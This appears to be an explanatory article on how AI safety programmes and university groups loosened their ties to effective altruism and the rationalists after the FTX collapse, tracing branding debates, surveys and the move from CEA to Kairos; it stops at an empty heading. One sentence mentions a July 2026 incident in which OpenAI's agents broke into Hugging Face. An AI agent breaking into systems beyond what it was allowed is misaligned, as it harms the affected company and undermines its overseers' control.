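# How AI safety distanced itself from the effective-altruist and rationalist names after 2022

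## The older routes into AI safety and the scandals of 2022 and 2023

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Until 2022, many people in the field had come to it through one of two communities, and often through both. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong and the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its members care about clear reasoning and worried about AI earlier than almost anyone else. After 2022, many AI safety programmes, funders and individuals loosened their visible ties to both names, some because the names had become a liability and others for reasons of money, law or convenience that would have applied anyway.

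### How the communities grew together

Yudkowsky came to AI safety first. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and within a few years he had concluded that a machine much smarter than people would by default endanger them. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote several hundred essays on probability, bias and belief, partly because he thought people who reasoned badly would never take the danger seriously. LessWrong opened in 2009 to host those essays and readers' arguments about them.

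EA started in Oxford with a different aim. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can to persuade people to give a tenth of their income to the charities that would do the most good with it, chiefly in global health. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, named after the length of a working life, which gives career advice on the same principle. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local EA groups and runs the EA Global conferences, dates from the same period.

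Effective altruists came to AI through an argument about scale. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If people who will live in the future matter as much as people alive now, such a risk threatens far more than any disease does, and even a small reduction in it could do more good than a great deal of ordinary charity. Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI posed such a risk. Effective altruists who accepted the argument then needed to learn about the technical problem, which the rationalists had been writing about for years.

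Shared funding tied the two groups more closely. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money given away by Open Philanthropy, which became the largest EA-linked funder of AI safety. Open Philanthropy funded research linked to the rationalists as well as CEA and 80,000 Hours. Lightcone Infrastructure, which maintains LessWrong, ran an office in Berkeley where AI safety researchers worked alongside people from EA organisations.

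The communities never merged. Many effective altruists worked on malaria or farm animal welfare and had no interest in AI, and plenty of rationalists disliked the EA label. Some researchers at universities and companies worked on the reliability of AI systems without belonging to either community. But for a student who wanted a job preventing an AI catastrophe and knew nobody in the field, the practical way in was through EA and LessWrong.

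### A newcomer in 2021

In the autumn of 2021, a computer science student might have come to AI safety by reading Yudkowsky's essays on LessWrong, or by finding the 80,000 Hours website while looking for career advice. The website put risks from AI at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems and offered free calls with an adviser. The adviser or the website might then have pointed her to the EA group at her university.

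The group runs an introductory programme of about eight weeks, in which a handful of students meet weekly to discuss set readings. The readings begin with the cost-effectiveness of charities, then cover animal welfare and the moral weight of future generations. AI comes late in the programme, as one application of a general way of thinking. If a student is most interested in AI, an organiser suggests a specialised reading course. The best known was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the EA group in Cambridge ran online from a curriculum by the researcher Richard Ngo. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work.) The specialised course also meets weekly in a small group, with a facilitator who may have taken it only a few months earlier.

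The next step was a research fellowship. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran summer projects, and over the winter of 2021–22 it helped to start MATS, which paired newcomers with established researchers as mentors. A newcomer might also go to an EA Global conference, where attendees spend most of their time in one-to-one meetings and many people in the field found collaborators and jobs. To keep working on her own after the fellowship, she could apply for a grant from Open Philanthropy, one of the smaller EA funds or, from February 2022, the FTX Future Fund.

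This entry route made applicants easy to screen. Completing one stage served as a recommendation for the next, and a mentor could assume that an applicant already knew the arguments and shared the motive. But a student who found EA's moral philosophy unpersuasive, or its social life odd, could drop out in week three without ever reaching the material on AI. And since almost every stage carried EA's name or LessWrong's, damage to those names could affect a newcomer at several points.

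### November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried was the best-known practitioner of "earning to give", the EA idea of taking a highly paid job to donate the proceeds. He said this was why he went into finance and later cryptocurrency. His exchange, FTX, made him for a time one of the richest people of his generation, and he pledged to give away nearly all of his fortune.

The FTX Future Fund was the part of Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy closest to AI safety. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, including $13.9 million to CEA and $15 million to Longview. MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, both advised Longview, and MacAskill also advised the fund. The movement's co-founder, its central organisation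 and its newest large donor were therefore closely connected.

In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that the balance sheet of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, relied heavily on a token that FTX had issued. The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November, as Reynolds (2022) reported the next morning in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and two others wrote in their resignation statement that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the money, and that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had promised. FTX filed for bankruptcy on Friday 11 November and Bankman-Fried resigned as its chief executive (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*).

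How much funding AI safety lost depends on what one counts. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, cites a New York Times figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. Most of that was one investment of about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic, which had already received the money. Grants to researchers, courses and student projects came to far less, but the recipients were small and had planned their year around the money.

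EA's reputation suffered immediately, and some of the harshest judgements came from inside the movement. MacAskill wrote on Twitter that he was enraged at Bankman-Fried and would be ashamed if EA's goodwill had "laundered fraud". He insisted that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles. Moskovitz, less protective of EA, wrote that it had either encouraged the conduct or supplied a convenient rationalisation for it, and that both were bad. Kahn pointed out that Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, gave to many of the same causes as Bankman-Fried, so much of AI safety depended on a donor who now had doubts about EA.

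A second question was who had known. In the EA Forum comments on the statement by Beckstead and colleagues, people who had left Alameda in a bitter split in 2018 described reckless trading, poor controls and a founder they did not trust. One wrote that colleagues had taken these concerns to EA leaders, though she had not been present. Another commenter had asked around in 2021 and heard only of a difficult break-up. The rationalist organization Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant, although one of its staff wrote that he had regarded Bankman-Fried as dishonest and had warned others about him. He said Lightcone took the money because doing so left other funders with more to spend elsewhere and because he expected it to come with more independence.

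In autumn 2022, the phrase "AI safety" was little known outside its own circles, and some readers of the business press first came across it in coverage of FTX's collapse. In *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*, published in Fortune's AI newsletter on 15 November, Kahn (2022) called the collapse the biggest AI story of the week because Bankman-Fried had been a major donor to the field.

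### The press and the OpenAI board

On 30 November 2022 Wired published "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", an essay by Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google had forced out of its AI ethics team two years earlier. Gebru argued that EA's billionaires were steering AI research and that their money was fueling a race to build harmful systems. The quotation marks around "AI safety" were part of the argument. Gebru and many researchers who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance saw the field itself as a product of EA, so a change of name would not have answered her criticism.

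Charlotte Alter reported in TIME on 3 February 2023 that seven women had described sexual misconduct in the EA community, ranging from harassment to assault. Several of the accounts came from the San Francisco Bay Area, where EA, rationalist and AI circles shared houses and parties as well as offices. Ellen Huet's article in Bloomberg Businessweek the following month focused more directly on the rationalists and described how fear of AI had harmed some of them. On 15 March, Alter reported in TIME that several people had warned EA leaders about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse, which supported part of what the former Alameda staff had written in November. By then the reputations of EA and rationalism had also suffered for reasons unrelated to cryptocurrency, and student organisers had to be ready for questions about how the community treated women.

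A few months later, events at OpenAI hurt EA's reputation with a different group, the people who build AI. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. Two of the departing directors who had voted to remove him had connections to EA. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a charity that housed EA organisations. A jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on 2 November, and journalists soon linked the two stories. Semafor titled its account "The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy".

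The evidence for an EA plot is thin. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who kept his board seat, both voted for the dismissal, and neither had a comparable tie to the movement. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm that reviewed the episode attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that worries about product safety had not driven the decision. OpenAI released that summary in March 2024, long after the story of an EA plot had become established. In parts of Silicon Valley, "effective altruist" had come to mean someone who would wreck a company out of fear of its product, and opponents of AI regulation kept using the term in that sense, up to the political attacks of 2026.

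### Who noticed

Most Americans did not notice any of this, or at least did not connect it with EA. In April 2022, before the scandal, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the movement, surveyed 6,130 people and weighted the results to match the US population. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* (2022) reports that about 19% claimed to have heard of EA. After checking whether they knew what it was, the researchers put the true figure at 2.6% and suspected that even this was too high.

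The researchers asked again on 6 October 2023, eleven months after FTX's bankruptcy. About 16% of respondents claimed to know the term "effective altruism", 3% gave some sign of knowing it, and roughly 1% passed a stricter test. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, the November 2023 post with these results, responded to a YouGov poll that had found 22% of Americans "familiar" with EA based only on their own word. The researchers saw no dramatic rise in awareness since FTX's collapse, though they added that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know of EA.

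One figure from this work is easy to misread. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey results that appeared on the EA Forum in June 2023, about 99% of the people who were aware of EA "did not mention FTX". That is a count of what people brought up of their own accord. It does not mean that 99% had never heard of FTX, or had not connected the two, and the post gives no sample size for it. When Rethink Priorities put the names themselves to about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025, 16% said they had heard of FTX and 20% of Bankman-Fried, while only 1–2% showed any real knowledge of EA. (Some 8% also claimed to know "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up, so figures for simple recognition run high.)

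In the 2025 survey, the few people who knew of EA tended to rate it lower if they had also heard of FTX. By the stricter test of awareness, the average rating was 4.4 among those who had heard of FTX and 5.6 among those who had not. This gap does not prove that the scandal turned people against a movement they had liked, since some of them may have learned of EA only because of Bankman-Fried. Between 65% and 70% of those aware of EA still viewed it favourably.

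Students, like the general public, rarely mentioned FTX when asked about EA. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers for Rethink Priorities found 233 students who had heard of EA, and 13 of them (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it. One commenter objected that neither question invited criticism, and that asking directly about negative opinions would have turned up more. In May 2023, CEA asked organisers of university groups to rate their worry about how their campus saw them on a ten-point scale, and the average was 3.8. Only two organisers mentioned FTX, both to say they had seen no effect.

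Committed members reacted far more strongly. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *FTX community response survey results*, analysed 1,312 responses from December 2022. Average satisfaction with the EA community had fallen by about half a point on a ten-point scale. More than half of the respondents said that the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's central organisations, and 31% had lost substantial trust in its public figures. Only a quarter had new concerns about EA's principles, but 38% said they were now less likely to associate with EA. Respondents who gave more weight to long-term causes, including AI risk, were less likely to say this than those who cared more about global poverty. So in the first weeks, the part of the movement from which AI safety drew its people was less inclined to step away from EA. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, before either TIME article.

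None of these surveys covered the people whose opinions would have mattered most to an AI safety programme: machine-learning researchers, officials, and Bay Area engineers and investors. The June 2023 collection reports that its compilers had heard that people in policy were "unusually spooked" by FTX. They found this plausible, though one suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimated how closely outsiders followed the movement's troubles. The surveys therefore cannot show whether a programme director who dropped the EA name in 2023 was reacting to a real change of mood among a few hundred important people or to her own embarrassment.

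### The other event of November 2022

Interest in AI rose steeply in the same months that EA's reputation fell. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and GPT-4 in March 2023. That same month, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest AI systems, and in November the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety.

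This makes almost every change of 2023 hard to interpret. Suppose a student group drops "effective altruism" from its posters, advertises a course on AI safety and doubles its membership. Its organisers may have been escaping a damaged name, or they may equally have seen that students now wanted to hear about AI and no longer needed eight weeks of moral philosophy to be persuaded that it mattered. The larger membership does not show which explanation is right, because a course on AI would probably have filled up in 2023 under any name. The same goes for the professionals who began to apply to fellowships that year, since some of them would have applied to an openly EA programme if they had come across one.

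An organisation that moved to a new funder or legal parent in 2023 may have done so because the Future Fund's money was gone, rather than to distance itself from effective altruism.

Some people wanted to separate the fields before FTX collapsed. In February 2022 Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued on the EA Forum that the case for working on AI needs no special theory about future generations. He wrote that even a one per cent chance of a catastrophe within our lifetimes is reason enough, and that recruiters should lead with it. In April the blogger Scott Alexander, who is widely read among rationalists, made a similar point, arguing that "existential risk" persuades more people than "longtermism" does and that the two recommend much the same work in practice. Student organisers also argued that year for AI safety programmes separate from EA groups, for reasons of reach and clarity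 that did not depend on Bankman-Fried's dishonesty.

Distancing here means a change that loosens a visible tie to EA or the rationalists, and it took four forms. An organisation could change its name. It could change its legal home, usually by a spin-out, in which a programme leaves its parent organisation to become independent. It could change its recruitment message, advertising AI policy or machine-learning research instead of a way to do the most good. Or a person could stop identifying as an effective altruist. These changes did not always happen together. A programme can take a neutral name and keep the same funder, staff and reading list, and a researcher can disown the label while still giving a tenth of her salary to the charities that EA recommends.

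For each organisation or person, one has to establish what changed, what stayed the same, what reasons people gave at the time, and what followed. The date of the first proposal is often the most useful evidence, because plans made before November 2022 cannot have been a response to FTX's collapse. Public explanations need some care because an organisation that wants to shed a label has little to gain from announcing it, and staff who look back years later may attribute more of the change to the scandal than their emails from the time would support.

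## University groups: from effective altruism to AI safety

Students began setting up AI safety groups separate from EA groups before FTX collapsed. In 2022 a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, urged students to start such groups and explained how to run one. Its author drew on courses from the semester just ended and knew of 16 university groups with substantial AI safety activity, compared with more than 80 EA groups. The author later updated the count to about 30 "as of November 2022", so the original advice came earlier.

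One of the author's reasons was that a course on AI safety attracted students whom a general EA programme would have missed. Another was that a club with AI safety in its name would be easier to advertise, because "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to AI or computing to the average computer science student. The author doubted that this mattered much overall. The author also suggested leaving "existential risk" out of the publicity to seem more mainstream.

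Most of the 16 were EA groups that ran an AI course alongside their usual programme. At Georgia Tech, the EA group advertised its course in the newsletter for computing students, and 36 people took part. Only four of the applicants had any previous contact with the group. New York University's EA group received more than 40 applications for a similar course weeks before the deadline.

Some Harvard students went further and founded a separate club, the Harvard AI Safety Team, in the spring of 2022. One founder wrote in an announcement that summer that it could have a more focused mission than the existing EA and existential-risk groups, make a different pitch, and be a "bigger tent" for people with varying motives. The founders filled the website and meetings with research and kept general talk of existential risk to a minimum, because they wanted members to find the problem interesting as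 well as important. At a typical meeting, members ate dinner, read a paper in silence for about an hour and then discussed it.

The first members nevertheless came through the older kind of outreach. For a semester beforehand, organisers had handed out *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, run reading groups and hosted weekly dinners. They then wrote individually to people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly all of them joined. The founder credited this outreach with much of the club's success. By the summer the club had more than 15 active members.

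That autumn the Harvard club and a sister group, MIT AI Alignment, advertised an introductory course and received over 230 applications. They enrolled about 130 people in 13 weekly reading groups, and about 60 were still attending at the start of December. The course lasted about ten weeks, so nearly all of them must have applied before FTX's bankruptcy and the release of ChatGPT that November. The organisers had presented AI safety mainly as an unusual technical problem and advertised to advanced mathematics and computing classes. More than a dozen people each put in over ten hours a week, and together they opened an office at Harvard and ran two retreats.

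### Five applications to one

Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's EA group and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative before he helped to run MIT AI Alignment and to set up the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which supports AI safety work at Harvard and MIT. In June 2023 he compared the two kinds of group in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building). He reported that AI safety programmes at MIT had received about five times as many applications as EA programmes over the previous year, with similar levels of outreach.

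The gap was wider still among applicants with relevant backgrounds. The AI safety programmes drew about two dozen students who had done well in international science competitions or had significant research experience, while the EA programmes drew very few. Graduate students and professors also engaged more with the AI safety groups. Jeyapragasan believed the pattern was similar at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with slightly smaller ratios. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon had also seen strong interest in AI safety there, and said few people went to both kinds of event.

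The ratio alone does not show how many students the EA name put off. In an invented example, 200 students apply to an AI safety course and 40 to an EA course on each of two campuses, a ratio of five to one. Without ChatGPT or the scandals, the first campus would have had 100 applicants for the AI course and 50 for the EA course, and the second would have had 100 for each. ChatGPT doubled applications to the AI course on both campuses, but the scandals cut applications to the EA course by 20% on the first and 60% on the second.

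To tell the two campuses apart, organisers would have to advertise the same AI course under two names, to similar students in the same term. Suppose the EA name now repels students interested in AI at the same rate as it repels everyone else. The AI course would then draw 160 applicants under the EA name on the first campus and 80 on the second, against 200 on either campus under a neutral name. Jeyapragasan had compared two different programmes, one about AI and one mostly about other things, in a year when AI was in the news. Even a proper test would leave open whether the missing students disliked EA or had simply never heard of it. (Researchers have since run experiments on labels, though not on this exact question.)

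The groups at Harvard and MIT attracted hundreds of applicants before ChatGPT and before FTX's bankruptcy, so a good part of the difference probably came from the topic itself and from organisers' efforts to advertise it. Jeyapragasan thought that EA's reputation had justifiably taken a big hit from the scandals, but that the effect on students at top universities seemed "much smaller than I initially expected", and that most of them saw FTX as a story about cryptocurrency. This fits the low awareness that Rethink Priorities found among students.

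An application is also a weak sign of commitment, so five times as many applicants may not mean five times as many people who stay. In autumn 2022, participants at MIT dropped out at a much higher rate than those at Harvard. The organisers suspected that this was due to the lack of an office, a late start and a dislike of reading groups at MIT.

Jeyapragasan gave another reason for separate groups, which was about appearances rather than fraud. Student organisers were spending money on salaries, offices and large venues, which looked odd in a group that called itself altruistic. He thought people would accept some of this spending more easily if it wasn't done in the name of charity, and that keeping it separate would protect EA from criticism.

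He did not expect the ideas to change much. Members of an AI safety group still had to decide which work would reduce the risk most, and he saw students asking that question. EAs wrote much of the reading and did much of the organising, so newcomers would meet them anyway and some would come to share their views. In his experience, though, the AI safety groups had put less emphasis than EA groups had on careful reasoning and on testing one's own beliefs.

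The post also contains serious doubts about the new groups. They were too new to show whether their members would end up in useful careers, and many of the people Jeyapragasan expected to have the most impact had come to EA first and switched to AI later. Some recruits might also go on to make AI more capable instead of safer. One commenter guessed that about one person would do so for every twenty who did safety research, which another commenter found too optimistic. Others knew people who had been through AI safety programmes, had not found safety jobs, and were working on capabilities or applying to do so.

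### What EA groups were for

Jeyapragasan's post was part of the *EA Strategy Fortnight*, an organised debate on the EA Forum, and CEA staff used it to defend EA groups. In *Why EA Community building*, Gledhill (2023) welcomed the AI safety groups and hoped CEA would collaborate with them. But he had heard from organisers who wondered whether to leave EA work because AI had become so prominent, and he thought a significant number of them should stay.

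Jessica McCurdy, also of CEA, set out the choice in more detail in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (2023). Campuses once had separate groups for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, but EA groups crowded out almost all of them. AI safety groups could do the same to EA groups, so keeping both might take deliberate effort. McCurdy also saw value in keeping options open, because some other problem might turn out to be more important, ideas about what the field lacked were changing quickly, and some of the people it would need might respond better to EA than to a direct appeal about AI. She acknowledged that many successful movements had organised around a specific problem rather than a general ideology.

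McCurdy was concerned with what would be lost if nobody on campus taught students how to choose between problems. The MIT ratio is based on application counts, which do not measure that loss.

People disputed whether EA groups did teach this. In August 2023 a former president of Columbia's EA group, who had just left the movement, published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Three months after joining, he had flown to San Francisco for an EA conference and a retreat. Nearly everyone at the retreat told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he had no time between conversations to look up counterarguments. He went home convinced, but came to feel that he had been duped. He wrote that other people in EA approved of his new belief without asking for his reasons, but expected him to justify himself once he began to doubt it.

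As president he repeated the pattern. In the last week of an introductory course, he asked five participants to name the most pressing problem. One said climate change, two said global health and two said AI safety, although neither of the last two had any background in AI. He encouraged the two who chose AI to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the rest. He concluded that the groups he knew best had become "factories" for producing people who cared about existential risk, while claiming to help students think for themselves. He admitted that his tone was more aggressive than he intended and that he mainly knew selective American universities.

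A group openly named for AI safety would answer part of this criticism, because students who join know what the organisers want them to work on. The author had also felt pressure to agree at the retreat, which the name would not remove.

William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, went further in his reply, writing that AI safety was now big enough that "it should have its own movement, separate from EA". He worried that AI safety would otherwise end up "eating EA", leaving no room for the open question of how to do the most good. He wrote this nine months after FTX's collapse but did not mention the scandal. Another commenter objected that many people, himself included, had come to AI safety by applying EA's principles, and that pushing their work out of the movement would betray those principles.

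The Columbia author also called his own pay for running the group outrageous, doubted that it had made him work harder, and expected the campus newspaper to write a damning article if it found out. The Washington Post had already reported on such payments in July 2023, in an article about AI safety groups on campus. An Open Philanthropy employee replied on the EA Forum that the article's top figure of $80,000 a year applied to someone working full-time in an expensive city, and that most organisers received far less. Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI over eight years, including EA and existential-risk work that was only partly related to AI. Less than 5% of that total had gone to student groups and courses. Presenting the groups as AI safety groups did little to hide their connection to EA, because a reporter could easily trace their money to an EA-linked funder.

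### Advice on how to look

By 2024 organisers had run separate AI safety groups for long enough to advise each other on how to present them. Agustín Covarrubias had run student groups in Chile before CEA hired him to support AI safety groups, and in May he published a guide, *Branding AI Safety Groups* (2024). He believed that many groups were putting off talented people at first glance without knowing it. In one of his examples, loosely based on real cases, a large EA group in a city starts a technical course on AI safety and advertises it to outsiders. Only a few people apply, and all of them already belong to the EA group.

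Covarrubias described four strategies:

- **Technical:** The group uses dark colours and the typefaces of computer code, and tries to seem clever and a little playful. This attracts programmers and puts off almost everyone else. Even within a computer science department it often appeals more to men than to women.
- **Institutional:** The group uses light colours and neutral language and displays its members' credentials or the names of its partners. This suits students of law and policy, but it conveys little energy and may bore technical people.
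- **Impact:** The group is warm and welcoming and leads with the problem it wants to solve. AI safety courses run by EA groups often look like this. People who are not yet convinced of the problem may lose interest, and the friendliness can make the group look less technically competent.
- **Broad appeal:** The group looks professional and has a strong message for anyone who thinks that AI will transform society. The drawback is that it speaks to no audience in particular.

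A group could combine these, for instance by giving its technical and policy courses separate pages. Covarrubias also insisted that groups must not use branding to hide their intentions. In the city group's case, he thought the problem was that the advertisement contained nothing to interest a technical audience, not that EA was involved. He told organisers to fix the advertisement without concealing the connection to EA.

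Covarrubias's strongest evidence was a "big jump in applications" at groups that had switched from EA to AI safety branding. This was the same kind of comparison as Jeyapragasan's and had the same weakness. When a commenter asked for data, he replied that organisers had not been good at collecting it, and that most of the guide rested on their anecdotes, general knowledge of marketing and his own experience. He hoped groups would try controlled comparisons.

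By that August, there were about 70 AI safety groups at universities. Many had grown out of EA groups and had recently become more independent. Organisers from 13 groups contributed to a collection of advice, some by writing accounts of their own group, and about 15 people at a workshop that month voted on a list of claims. They disagreed on whether an AI safety group should actively distance itself from EA. Those in favour feared that EA's reputation would affect how people saw AI safety groups, and that students curious about either AI or EA would be put off by the other. Those against pointed to shared organisers and to the motivation that EA gave people.

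They were less divided on the more practical question of which campus clubs to work with. By nine votes to three and a half, they rejected the idea that joint social events with the campus EA club were fine. They supported working with an AI ethics club by eight votes to a half, even though people in that field had often criticised AI safety. Everyone approved of working with an ordinary AI club.

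The organisers also agreed, by nine votes to a half, that advertising should openly mention catastrophic risk. This reversed the 2022 advice to leave "existential risk" off the posters. But by eight votes to three and a half, they opposed being as truthful as possible if that meant sounding "doomy". Harvard's club had played down existential risk when it began, but it later became the AI Safety Student Team, and by 2025 its *Our Mission* opened with the aim of reducing catastrophic risks from AI. These groups moved away from EA while becoming more open about the worry that had brought EA to AI.

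Organisers at the workshop were very confident that graduate students are generally hard to attract, which qualifies Jeyapragasan's report about older students. They also thought that most large groups did too little to reach professors. Jeyapragasan's comparison may still be right, since EA groups had probably found it harder to attract older students, but a better name had not solved the problem.

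### From CEA to Kairos

While the groups changed their names one by one, the programme that supported them also left CEA, EA's central organisation. CEA had long run the Organizer Support Program, which paired students who ran EA groups with experienced mentors. In 2023 the programme began to include AI safety groups as a pilot, mainly because no other organisation specialised in helping them.

*Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) set out a plan for CEA to develop a separate project for AI safety groups and make it independent within about six months. The existing programme's public identity was still "heavily focused on EA groups", and Covarrubias wanted the new project to have its own, especially if it was to reach people outside the movement. It would need at least a name, a logo and a basic website. Aside from image concerns, he argued that AI safety groups needed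 technical training and their own ways of explaining themselves, and that advice written for EA groups covered neither. The plan linked to Jeyapragasan's comparison and did not mention FTX or any other scandal. Covarrubias did observe that the stigma attached to AI safety was fading fast in government and universities, which made an identity based on AI safety alone more attractive than it would have been a few years earlier.

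In April 2024, CEA advertised for a second co-founder and offered to pay that person until late July, by which time the project would know whether it had funding. The advertisement described AI safety groups as "not inherently linked to EA" and said independence would let the project work with a wider range of organisers. The split was already visible in May, when Covarrubias invited students to apply either to the Organizer Support Program or to a new Fieldbuilder Support Program for AI safety groups.

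The new organisation announced itself in October 2024 as Kairos, an ancient Greek word for the right moment to act. It took over the Fieldbuilder Support Program from CEA and became the home of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), then in its fifth round. SPAR pairs people early in their careers with experienced researchers for three-month, part-time online projects. A student introduced to AI safety by her university group could therefore do her first research project through the same organisation that supported the group.

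In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. It had already passed the funding of EA groups to CEA. Its staff explained that they generally preferred to move small grants elsewhere when they could find a suitable organisation, and that students would benefit from more active support than a large funder could give. Neither reason concerns reputation, and the earlier transfer to CEA makes the explanation more credible, because a funder that wanted to hide its ties to EA would be unlikely to start by giving more responsibility to EA's central organisation.

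Kairos's *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (2025) described the resulting programme, which combined the mentoring with the grants. A group first received $500 and later a budget that its organisers drew up with their mentor. For groups without a legal entity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that handles administration for researchers, would hold the money and issue a payment card with a spending limit. Kairos offered personal stipends only to selected graduate students. This was narrower than the arrangement the Columbia author had criticised, but Kairos did not present the change as a response to him. EA groups could not apply and had to go to CEA instead.

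| | Support for AI safety groups in 2023 | Support for AI safety groups in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Organizer Support Program | Pathfinder |
| Audience | Organisers of EA groups, with AI safety groups as a pilot | Organisers of AI safety and AI policy groups |
| Legal home | CEA | Kairos, an independent nonprofit |
| Source of grants to groups | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), through Kairos |
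| Staff | Covarrubias joins CEA as support lead | Covarrubias is co-director of Kairos |
| Method | Mentoring by experienced organisers, workshops | The same, together with grants |

Kairos told students that grant sizes and the standard for winning a grant would stay about the same. For students who already ran an AI safety group, the main differences were the name on the application form and having a single place to apply. The change mattered more to students with no connection to EA, who could now get a mentor and a budget without dealing with an EA organisation. Pathfinder (2026) describes itself to these students as a selective fellowship that prepares them and their groups' members for careers in AI safety.

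### Growth, and who still finds the way in

Kairos grew very quickly in 2026. In late summer it announced that Coefficient Giving had committed $50 million to it over two years (Kairos, 2026). Open Philanthropy's figures from 2023 imply that it had spent less than half as much, under $25 million, on all student groups and courses in the previous eight years. The comparison is rough, because Kairos also runs workshops for people moving into careers in AI safety or biosecurity and a residency for people who want to manage projects rather than do research. It also plans to open an incubator for new organisations in early 2027.

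The programmes had expanded as well. Pathfinder had gone from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025) announced in *SPAR Spring 2026* that SPAR would offer more than 130 projects in its spring 2026 round and add biosecurity to its subjects. Six months later, SPAR had 6,000 applications, up from 2,400, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos had grown from three staff in January to 12 by the time of the announcement.

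Kairos's own account suggests that this growth came from news about AI rather than from the neutral name. Many applicants said that recent events had sparked their interest, including Anthropic's powerful model Claude Mythos and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Kairos also found that the number of strong applications had risen more slowly than the total. As in 2023, news about AI was bringing people in while organisers were changing how they recruited.

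Kairos counted about 80 people who had joined its programmes and later found full-time work at core AI safety organisations, which is the best available measure of its results. Staff used an AI agent to search for past participants' current jobs and checked each case by hand. They called the count conservative and believed that Kairos had made the main difference for a large share of the 80, many of whom had done no other programme. But Kairos was assessing its own work, and nobody knows how many of these people would have found a similar job without it. In the comments, one reader feared that the organisation was spreading itself too thin. Another asked how it would keep the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster, a worry that Jeyapragasan's readers had also raised in 2023. A student organiser replied that Kairos screened applicants carefully for people who cared about the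 outcome.

Forecasts about AI have also changed the groups' audience, for reasons unrelated to EA's name. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, which collects ideas from a later workshop for organisers, advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, because powerful AI may arrive soon. Kairos once had a similar concern and considered shifting away from early-career people. By 2026 it had decided that the most promising of them were becoming useful within five to nine months, so it put more money into student groups.

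Even so, Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States. Their list of universities without one included New York University, where the EA group's AI course had drawn more than 40 applications in 2022. Student groups depend on a few people who soon graduate, and organisers at the 2024 workshop named finding successors as a significant challenge.

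Chin and Rodskog, who work in partnership with Kairos, wanted to search for founders directly because so few students came forward unprompted. A student at a university without a group had to learn that support existed. In Chin and Rodskog's experience, this usually happened through long reading online, a personal recommendation, a workshop like those Kairos now runs, or an EA Global conference. They asked for names on the EA Forum.

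## Training programmes: BlueDot Impact, MATS and the Center for AI Safety

Student groups could use an introductory AI safety course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, that EA Cambridge had already put online. In 2022 the course passed to a new organisation, BlueDot Impact, which estimated by early 2024 that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula. Graduates who wanted to do research could apply to MATS. Machine-learning students could take a course from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. All three organisations present AI safety as a profession or an academic subject. BlueDot and CAIS chose their names before FTX collapsed, and MATS dropped the name of its parent organisation in 2023.

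### BlueDot Impact

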